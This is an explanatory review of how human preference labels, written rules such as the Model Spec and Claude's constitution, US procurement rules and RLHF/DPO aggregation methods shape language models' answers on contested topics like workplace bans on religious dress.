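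All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering wrote the answers. For some answers, the researchers told it to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality, so the answers varied in outlook as well as quality.

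People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. A regression that accounted for country, age and the other traits showed several differences between groups.

| Comparison | What they rated | Difference in odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher |
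| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 27.1% higher |
| Black against white participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black against white participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |

The "18% less toxic" that Ali and colleagues report for men's ratings is a change in odds, and the practical difference is smaller. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26% of men would. In the abstract, the 27.9% figure is for emotional awareness, but in the results section and the regression tables it is for sensitivity. This error changes little because the figures for emotional awareness and sensitivity are so close. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

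Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

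The choice of labellers therefore changed the models, though modestly. What the gaps mean is less clear, partly because of how the researchers built the pairs. Participants rated single answers instead of comparing two, and the researchers then marked the higher-rated answer as chosen and the lower-rated one as rejected. Each person saw only five items from a pool of about 1,760, so the two ratings in a pair probably came from different people in most cases. A lenient person may have rated one answer and a strict person the other, in which case the label partly reflects who happened to see which answer. If one person had rated both, their leniency would have cancelled out.

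Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did, but models trained on those higher ratings scored lower on it. A possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that people who rate most answers highly distinguish less sharply between better and worse ones, so a model learns less from their preference pairs.

Raters within the same group also often disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. "Conservative ratings" are thus an average of often differing views. The groups were small, too. The 138 Black participants rated five answers each, which provided at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from that group to train on.

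GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. Averaging would remove most random errors but not a consistent bias. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness similarly to white liberals, models trained on white liberals' ratings will look better for that reason alone. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed conservative and Black participants to rate the trained models' answers too.

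Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of merging the toxicity ratings before training. The table shows how much each one lowered the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with the untrained models.

| Method | Ratings kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every person's rating, as separate data | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
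| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only items on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which is plausible, and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The table is weak evidence for the second conclusion, because averaging also merges a minority's ratings into a single number, and it worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings.

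Each item had about three raters and the scale had five points, so quite often no two raters would have agreed and the tie-break would have picked one rating at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than random selection. With more raters per item, it might do considerably better. Requiring full consensus left only about 15% of the items, or roughly 260, so its poor result may simply come from a lack of data.

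The study measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not stance, so it doesn't show whether training on conservatives' ratings would make a model more likely to answer "For" on religious dress.

### Written rules

Developers can reduce the influence of labellers' views by telling them what to prefer, which moves much of the decision to whoever writes the rules. OpenAI released the first version of its main public rulebook, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It said then that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers working on RLHF, but had not yet done so with that version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, lists default behaviours that include assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. A later version, outlined in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, keeps the objective point of view and has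 a separate rule about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how these rules rank. Objectivity is a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. Labellers should therefore choose Balanced over For when a user asks "Should employers be allowed to ban religious dress at work?", but For over Balanced when the user writes "Give me the best case for letting employers ban religious dress". A labeller who skims the prompt will get one of these pairs wrong.

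The Model Spec also contains short examples that closely resemble preference pairs, with one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the other starts by dwelling on whether such a company can be ethically justified. The same standard would count against an answer that lectures a shop owner about prejudice when he asks how to word a dress code.

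Finding out how far these examples and rules govern the real labels is much harder. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and avoids tying it to a particular training recipe. It admits that training can lag behind the Spec and accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. OpenAI's published tests measure how well its finished models follow the rules, but they can't show how labellers applied the rules, because a model can learn the same behaviour in other ways. One is deliberative alignment, in which developers teach a model the text of the rules and train it to reason about them before it answers.

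The reported link between rules and labels is more direct at xAI, which makes the Grok models. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had told its "tutors", who write and assess training answers, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The report drew on internal documents and interviews with workers. The documents reportedly said Grok should avoid subjects such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism unless the user raised them. Some workers told the outlet that the training seemed to favour right-wing views.

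That account relies on leaked documents and workers' impressions, and the instructions may have changed since. If it is accurate, it shows how a rule against bias can introduce bias. A complete Balanced answer has to include the claim that dress bans mainly harm Muslim women, which is a standard argument on the Against side, but a tutor watching for "woke ideology" might mark the answer down for including it.

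### AI judges with written principles

The best-known method that relies on an AI judge is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in December 2022. They called their list of written principles a constitution. In the first stage, a model answers hostile prompts, criticises its answers using one of these principles, and rewrites them. The researchers use the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

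The second stage produces preference pairs. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model receives both, along with one principle picked at random from a list of 16. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each answer being better. They obtained about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness this way and added about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the combined set, then used that model for reinforcement learning.

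Since the judge gives a probability p that answer A is better than answer B, instead of simply naming a winner, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, where p is the judge's probability that Balanced is better than For, and d is Balanced's score minus For's. If p is 70%, the reward model learns to score Balanced 0.85 higher, and if p is 95%, 2.94 higher. The labels therefore record how confident the judge was, but Bai and colleagues found that the judge became overconfident when it reasoned step by step before choosing. In that setting they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the difference in score at about 0.41.

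The people who draft the principles may never have thought about dress codes, but their wording can decide a divisive question like this one before the judge reads any answers. Suppose the judge compares Against with Balanced using a principle that favours the answer least discriminatory on grounds of religion. It might give Against an 80% chance of being better. With a principle that favours fairness to both sides, it might give Against 20%. If each principle is used equally often, the average is 50% and the reward model learns no preference between the two answers. If the list also has a second principle about discrimination that leads the judge to give Against 80%, the average rises to 60% and the reward model learns to prefer Against.

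The principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 included one, adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that favoured the answer least discriminatory on grounds such as religion and political opinion.

Ali and colleagues object that Constitutional AI bypasses human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance, and so risks enforcing a narrow set of values. This is a reasonable objection, but collecting human judgments doesn't solve the problem if the developer then reduces them to a single preferred answer. Outsiders can at least read and criticize a published constitution, and a developer who changes a principle can cheaply have all the pairs judged again. But outsiders can't see how the judging model interprets a word like "fair". The model learned that interpretation from its own training data, including any preference pairs its developers used.

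In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which gives rules and explains the reasoning behind them. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer political opinions. Claude should also stay accurate on sensitive subjects. On the religious-dress question, Balanced fits both the constitution and the Model Spec better than For or Against. Neither company lets balance override facts, so an answer that treats the settled point of EU law as open should lose under either set of rules.

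Anthropic has been more explicit than OpenAI about how it uses its written rules to produce training data. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, notes that Anthropic describes training its models against a constitution. Anthropic added, when it announced the 2026 version, that Claude uses the constitution to create synthetic training data, including rankings of responses. At least some of the labels therefore come from the written rules. Anthropic has not said how many of those rankings concern contested topics, or how often people check them.

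### The US government's rules for vendors

A customer can also press a developer to change its standards. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second, "ideological neutrality", is that models should be nonpartisan and that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases and social agendas it is meant to exclude.

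Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed instructions in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must also give staff a way to report answers that break the principles, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years unless his office decides otherwise.

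The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles*, an acquisition letter from May 2026, describes truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.

The memo has little to do with preference labels directly. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, its system or its data, user guides, and a channel for complaints. None of these has to reveal who compared the training answers or what instructions they had. An agency that wants more can ask about post-training, and Vought suggests several topics:

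- what the developer did that affects factual accuracy
- how the system prompt tells the model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- what the developer's own tests for bias found, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics

The prompt pairs in the last item are a testing tool, not preference pairs. A tester might ask a model for the case for a dress ban and then the case against it, and check whether it makes an equal effort on both. Labellers and preference data aren't on the list, although an agency could ask about them under the general heading of post-training. Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. A vendor might argue that its labelling guidelines are sensitive too.

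The word "intentionally" limits the neutrality principle further. A developer who instructs labellers to prefer the answer "Against" on bans on religious dress would seem to break it, unless users can readily see that instruction. A developer who gives no instruction but hires labellers who mostly oppose such bans may end up with the same pairs without intending any slant. The truth-seeking principle would help little, since the dispute is about values. An agency would have the best chance of noticing the slant by testing the finished model, because a test can detect it whether or not anyone intended it.

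## What happens when labellers disagree

A developer can recruit labellers from both sides of the dispute over religious dress, give them even-handed instructions, and still end up with a model that takes one side almost every time. RLHF and DPO both place answers on a single scale, which merges the labellers' conflicting choices into one ranking. Training can then magnify even a small lead for one side.

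### From a 60% majority to a 98% model

Suppose 100 labellers compare For with Against, and 60 choose For. If the developer keeps all 100 labels as separate pairs, the best-fitting reward model gives For a 60% chance of winning, so For scores ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405 higher than Against. At this stage, the reward model accurately reflects the split.

The next stage can exaggerate the labellers' 60/40 split. In the optimal model, the odds of arguing For rather than Against are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model is evenly split, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which matches the labellers' 60%. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model argues For about 98% of the time.

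| Labellers who prefer For | Model's share of For, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 79% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

The last two columns use the ends of the range that developers commonly choose for DPO.

DPO reaches the same result. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.405 requires the log-ratio of the two answers to rise by 4.05. The two sets of pairs balance at that point, because each of the 60 pairs where labellers chose For has a weight of 0.4 and each of the 40 where they chose Against has a weight of 0.6. The average loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, so a developer watching it would see almost no progress while the model went from evenly split to one-sided. Stopping training early weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

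Some developers discard the split before training starts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and treat the minority's labels as noise. The 60 and the 40 then become one pair that prefers For, identical to a pair from a unanimous panel. No finite score gap minimises the loss on such a pair, so the gap keeps growing until the developer stops training or something else limits it. (Keeping every rating worked better than voting in Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment.)

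### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a preference above 70% becomes one above 99%. They attribute the collapse mainly to the reference model rather than to β.

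In the earlier example, the SFT model argued Against nine times out of ten. If 60% of labellers prefer For, training that model with β = 1 raises For's share only to 14%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises it to 87%. A β of about 0.16 would give 60%, but only for this prompt, since other prompts will have different starting points and majorities. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

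Xiao and colleagues looked for this in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared how likely the reference model was to write each one. One answer was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of the gap in likelihood, because each added token makes a text less probable.

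That makes the experiment weak evidence about stance. Two Balanced answers of different lengths would show the same lopsided probabilities even though they take the same position. A better test would sample many answers to one question and count how often each position appears. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues came closer to this in 2023, using opinion-survey questions, and found that models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant view. Collapse during preference training could produce that pattern, but so could other parts of training.

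### Strong and weak preferences

A vote doesn't show how much people care, so preserving the 60–40 split would still leave out something that matters. Suppose that 55% of people support dress bans and 45% oppose them, and that they value the answers as follows.

| Answer | Value to supporters (55%) | Value to opponents (45%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
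| Against | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

Balanced is the best answer on average. Supporters lose a tenth of a point if they get Balanced instead of For, while opponents gain nine tenths. But if everyone always picks the answer they value more, For beats Balanced by 55 to 45 and beats Against by the same margin. A reward model trained on these choices will rank For first.

Labellers who sometimes make mistakes can produce a better result than labellers who never do. Suppose each person chooses between two answers with the logistic probability σ(difference in value). Supporters value For only slightly more than Balanced, so they pick it 52% of the time. Opponents care much more and pick Balanced 71% of the time. Overall, Balanced wins by about 58% to 42%. The result reflects how strongly people care, because votes from people who hardly care nearly cancel out.

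This only works if people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. If the labellers became ten times as sensitive to differences in value, Balanced would still win by 60 to 40. At thirty times, supporters would almost always choose For, which they only slightly prefer, and it would lead by 52 to 48. So a developer who trains labellers to choose very consistently might lose the information about how strong their preferences are. Labellers can also be perfectly consistent about something trivial, such as always preferring the answer without a spelling mistake.

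### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's opinion of dress bans or the standard the labeller applied. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines preferences across hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

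The Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the labellers choose without error and the developer adds Refusal, which both camps rank below Balanced but above the opposing argument.

| Answer | Borda score without Refusal | Borda score with Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| For | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced | 50% | 67% |
| Against | 45% | 45% |
| Refusal | – | 33% |

The For answer still beats each of the others head to head, but Balanced now has the highest score because everyone prefers it to Refusal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to choose the answer that wins every head-to-head contest. Some people would welcome that on a divisive question. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those a narrow majority likes best, and critics of the rule object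 that this gives bland answers an advantage.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. If the pool contained nine slightly different versions of For instead of one, with labellers split evenly between any two versions, For would move back into first place, by 51.4% to 50.9%. Models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the ranking can depend on which position the sampling model happened to repeat. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers in the pool. Developers who use it must decide how to measure similarity, and a measure based on wording might treat a For answer and an Against answer as near-copies because they share most of their words.

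Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Divisive answers almost by definition break the requirement that the distribution be the same. In the example, everyone values Balanced at 0.9, while some people value For at 0 and others at 1.

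Better mathematics can't always fix this problem. If both camps valued Balanced at 0.1 instead of 0.9, labellers who made no errors would still make the same choices among For, Balanced and Against, but Balanced would have the lowest average value instead of the highest. No method could distinguish these two populations using only the comparisons. This is a simple case of a more general impossibility result that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove.

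Voting rules also give people reasons to lie. When Refusal is in the pool, supporters of dress bans can help For by claiming to prefer Refusal to Balanced. Balanced's score then drops from 67% to 48%, and For wins. There is no evidence here that labellers do this, and most would not know how the developer merges their choices, but an organised group could vote this way.

Real reward models may not follow the Borda count, because they score all answers to all prompts with one set of parameters. A change that improves the fit on common comparisons can therefore worsen it on rare ones. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second.

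### How much value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value can be lost when a method merges people's differing preferences. They define a method's distortion as the highest average value that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value that the method's model achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average value they could have had.

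Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses one answer over another with probability σ(s × difference in value), where s measures how consistently people act on their preferences. They write s as β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO. They also assume that the developer can collect as many comparisons as needed.

Even then, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below s/2 when s is large. Suppose s = 5, and a fifth of people value Against at 1 and For at 0, perhaps because they would lose their jobs under a ban. The other four fifths mildly prefer For, valuing it at 0.1 and Against at 0. Their combined choices split almost exactly 50–50, although the average value of Against is 0.20 and that of For is 0.08. The minority's stronger preference has some effect, since a fifth of the people tie with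 four fifths, but it counts for less than it should. This is because the logistic curve flattens out, so a person who cares ten times as much doesn't get ten times the influence.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the model isn't required to stay near a reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s for large s and at most on the order of s², and DPO's distortion is the same. Adding that requirement makes the worst-case distortion grow exponentially with s, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

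The exponential case could easily arise with divisive prompts. Suppose s = 5 again, and 97% of people value Balanced at 1, For at 0.2 and Against at 0. The other 3% value Against at 1 and the other two at 0. In a direct comparison, For would beat Against by 71 to 29. But suppose nearly every pair in the dataset compares something with Balanced. For wins 3.2% of its comparisons with Balanced and Against wins 3.6%, because the 3% strongly prefer Against, so the reward model puts Against ahead of For. If the reference model almost never writes Balanced answers and training can't move it far, the trained model will mostly write For or Against answers, and training will favour Against, even though its average value is less than a sixth of For's.

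Gölz and colleagues find that a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It looks for a model whose answers at least tie, on average, with those of any other model that stays equally close to the reference, and it does this without scoring answers individually. If For beats Against, Against beats Balanced and Balanced beats For, the resulting model gives each of them some of the time.

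The guarantee is about average value, though, and doesn't protect minorities. In the error-free example, For beats every other answer by 55 to 45, so Nash learning without a reference model would choose For every time. Like RLHF, it can turn a small majority into unanimity.

All of these are worst cases that Gölz and colleagues constructed to test the limits, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The framework also assumes that a value of 0.9 means the same thing for two different people, which many economists and philosophers would dispute.

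### Asking people for more

Developers can recover some of the information lost in two-way comparisons by asking labellers to pick the best of three answers. For example, everyone in one population might be indifferent between For, Balanced and Against and choose at random, while in another, half the people firmly rank them in that order and half firmly rank them in reverse. Every two-way comparison would split 50–50 in both populations. If people picked the best of all three, the indifferent population would give each answer a third of the votes, while the divided one would give half to For, half to Against and none to Balanced.

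Halpern and colleagues survey proofs of this kind. One result shows that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a group of indifferent people from an evenly divided group, but two comparisons per person can identify the groups in the population. Another shows that best-of-three choices can nearly identify them too. Both results depend on assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. The time a labeller takes to decide can also give some idea of how strong their preference is. Most preference datasets can't support these methods, because they don't record which labels came from the same person.

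However labellers are questioned, their disagreements won't show if the answers they compare are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people, from representative samples in five countries, with the answers of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Because the candidate answers were so alike, ordinary ways of collecting preference data failed to capture people's differences, even on two of the best-known dimensions along which values vary around the world.

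If a model writes four Balanced answers about religious dress, supporters and opponents of bans can choose only between wordings. They may well choose the same one, and the dataset will appear to show a consensus that doesn't exist. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to produce a set of deliberately different answers, which made it easier for training methods to learn conflicting preferences. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries. Developers need varied answers to benefit from any of the methods below, because no merging rule can use preferences that labellers had no chance to express.

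### Matching the split

Xiao and colleagues propose to make the model's answers match the labellers' preferences in proportion. They replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model with a reward for variety, and maximise the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If For scores 0.405 higher than Against, the split between them is 60–40, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them.

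In its pure form, the new rule damages the writing, and it made OPT-1.3B almost unusable. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and without a reference model the reward for variety makes them more likely too. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to answers that are already fairly likely under the reference model, and keep the old penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's by 30%, from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, which is closer to what developers use, the best setting reduced it by 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. At β = 1, the average answer also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and the answers became less varied by the researchers' own measure.

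Even a perfect match may not be what users want. Six users in ten, at random, would get an argument for dress bans, and the other four would get an argument against them. Someone who asked twice might get opposite answers. The model would represent the population over thousands of conversations, but each answer would present only one side. And if 10% of labellers preferred a false or demeaning answer, the model would give that answer 10% of the time.

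### Protecting the worse-off group

Other methods aim to keep the model from fitting any one group too badly. Ramesh and colleagues published a group-robust version of DPO in 2024. It computes the DPO loss separately for each group of labellers and minimises the largest of these losses by giving more weight during training to the groups the model currently fits worst. They tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from different countries, and it improved results for the worst-served groups.

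When two groups want exactly opposite things, the method leaves the model unchanged. If supporters always choose For over Against and opponents always choose Against over For, any move towards one group raises the other's loss, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when the margin is zero. If the reference model argues Against 90% of the time, the trained model will too. The majority no longer has an advantage from its size, but the developer has in effect kept whatever balance the SFT model already had.

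MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) instead sorts labellers into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and trains one language model to maximise the average reward of the least satisfied group. With the values in the earlier table, the For answer gives opponents 0, the Against answer gives supporters 0, and the Balanced answer gives both groups 0.9, so MaxMin-RLHF selects the Balanced answer. Chakraborty and colleagues report large gains for minority groups without losses for the majority, in tests where the groups wanted different qualities in the text, such as brevity or a positive tone.

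But comparing groups to find the "least satisfied" one requires their scores to share a scale. Bradley-Terry scores don't share one, because only the differences between scores within each group are meaningful. The developer has to decide how to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

The max-min rule can also give a tiny group great influence. Suppose 2% of people think a chatbot shouldn't discuss religion at all, and value Refusal at 0.5 and everything else at 0.1, while everyone else values Refusal at 0.2 and Balanced at 0.9. If we ignore the reference model, the best policy under this rule refuses about 73% of the time. Both methods also depend on which groups are counted. A developer may define the groups by country or religion, or an algorithm may find them by clustering.

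Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which doesn't need group labels. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign of possible disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The share of variation that the answers could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop indicated that something besides the answers affected the combined labels, though the method had not been told what it was.

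A developer can then train cautiously by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. In the same experiment, on prompts designed to get round safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time and a cautious one 13% of the time. But the cautious model was less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. On religious dress, caution should favour Balanced over For and Against, since nobody in the example strongly dislikes Balanced, but it could just as easily favour evasive answers that offend no one.

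### Separate and personal models

A developer can also stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train a reward model for each segment of the population, and others that learn a small set of shared components and estimate each user's mix of them from a few of that user's choices. *PLURIHARMS* gives some support to the second approach, since demographic group was a poor predictor of people's standards of harm. With several reward models, a developer could offer several different answers, pick the one that fits the user, or choose one at random.

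Personalisation seems harmless on matters of taste, but on religious dress it would tend to give For answers to people who already support bans and Against answers to people who oppose them. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit it. The system would also have to infer a user's views on religion, which many users wouldn't want. A slate avoids both problems, but it makes the reader work through several answers, and a single good Balanced answer may serve the same purpose in less space.

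### Whether to merge preferences at all

Some critics think the search for a better merging rule starts from the wrong question. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. A population may strongly support a discriminatory policy, and people may prefer something because they are misinformed or have adapted to unfair treatment. On this view, a finding that 60% prefer For is little evidence that For is the better answer. Neuman also warns that one moderate answer can hide incompatible views. For example, an answer recommending that employers "accommodate staff where reasonable" would hide what each side believes, which a properly Balanced answer would show.

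Developers also need to decide whose preferences to merge, because even a precise rule for merging them is of limited use without that decision. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and placed 75 in a category that treats the task as merging and optimising preferences. Across the literature, researchers often failed to define the population they wanted to serve or to give a theoretical justification for their choices.

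Defenders of merging labellers' preferences can reply that the alternative is usually to follow someone else's preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a written constitution comes from merging people's views about principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every preference-training objective contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. Making the rule explicit at least lets outsiders check it for specific faults, such as ignoring a unanimous preference. Neuman accepts that preferences are relevant evidence, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight they deserve.

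Merging labellers' preferences is hardest to defend where an answer can be wrong. A majority that misunderstands EU law would teach the model a falsehood, and a majority that enjoys demeaning jokes shouldn't decide whether the model writes them. Merging is easier to defend on questions of value, particularly if labellers judge how a model should handle a dispute instead of which side should win. In the worked example, the two camps could never agree on For or Against, but both were nearly satisfied with Balanced. That result depends entirely on the assumption that both rate Balanced at 0.9, and we can't tell from most preference datasets whether real supporters and opponents of dress bans would rate it nearly that high.

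## What preference data and reward models reward on race, religion and gender

People who raise contested subjects with a chatbot tend to reward balance, provided the chatbot engages with the question. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets, including PRISM, whose participants often picked subjects that divide their own communities. They estimated that a neutral, non-partisan tone raised an answer's chance of winning in PRISM by about 9 percentage points, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 and declining to express one lowered it by 14. Judging by these estimates, Balanced would usually beat For and Against on the religious-dress question, and Refusal would do badly. But a Balanced answer that opens by saying it has no personal opinions might lose some of its advantage.

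A reward model trained on such pairs won't necessarily score answers the same way. Developers usually build it from a language model already trained on many arguments about headscarves, so a slant in its scores may come from the pairs or from pretraining. The source matters because better labels should remove a slant learned from the pairs but may not remove one learned in pretraining. To find the source, researchers have to change the pairs while keeping the base model fixed, or vice versa. Most have only tested finished reward models, which can't show where a slant came from.

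### What separates chosen from rejected answers

Movva and colleagues looked for differences between paired answers without choosing in advance which ones to test. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into recognisable parts, expressed each difference using about 4 of 32 features. A language model described each feature after reading example pairs, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, allowing for length. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

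The table gives some of the results. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion when asked | +11 | 4% |
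| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |

These effects don't divide neatly into style and substance, but most of the largest ones concern an answer's form or whether it responds to the question. An LMArena voter who has no view on dress bans will probably still prefer a tidy answer with headings to an angry paragraph. The datasets also differ in how they reward caution. Noncommittal framing, with disclaimers and hypotheticals, lowered an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 21 points, so the same Balanced answer could do well in PRISM and poorly on LMArena.

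The analysis could easily miss differences in stance. On average, the features recovered about 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they leave out most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. With 32 features per dataset, a difference in stance that appears only in a few hundred pairs about religion is unlikely to get its own feature.

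Preference labels can also give a model a slant that no labeller intended. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that many of these answers brought up sustainability unprompted, for instance in reply to a request for formal outfits. They warn that a reward model might also penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

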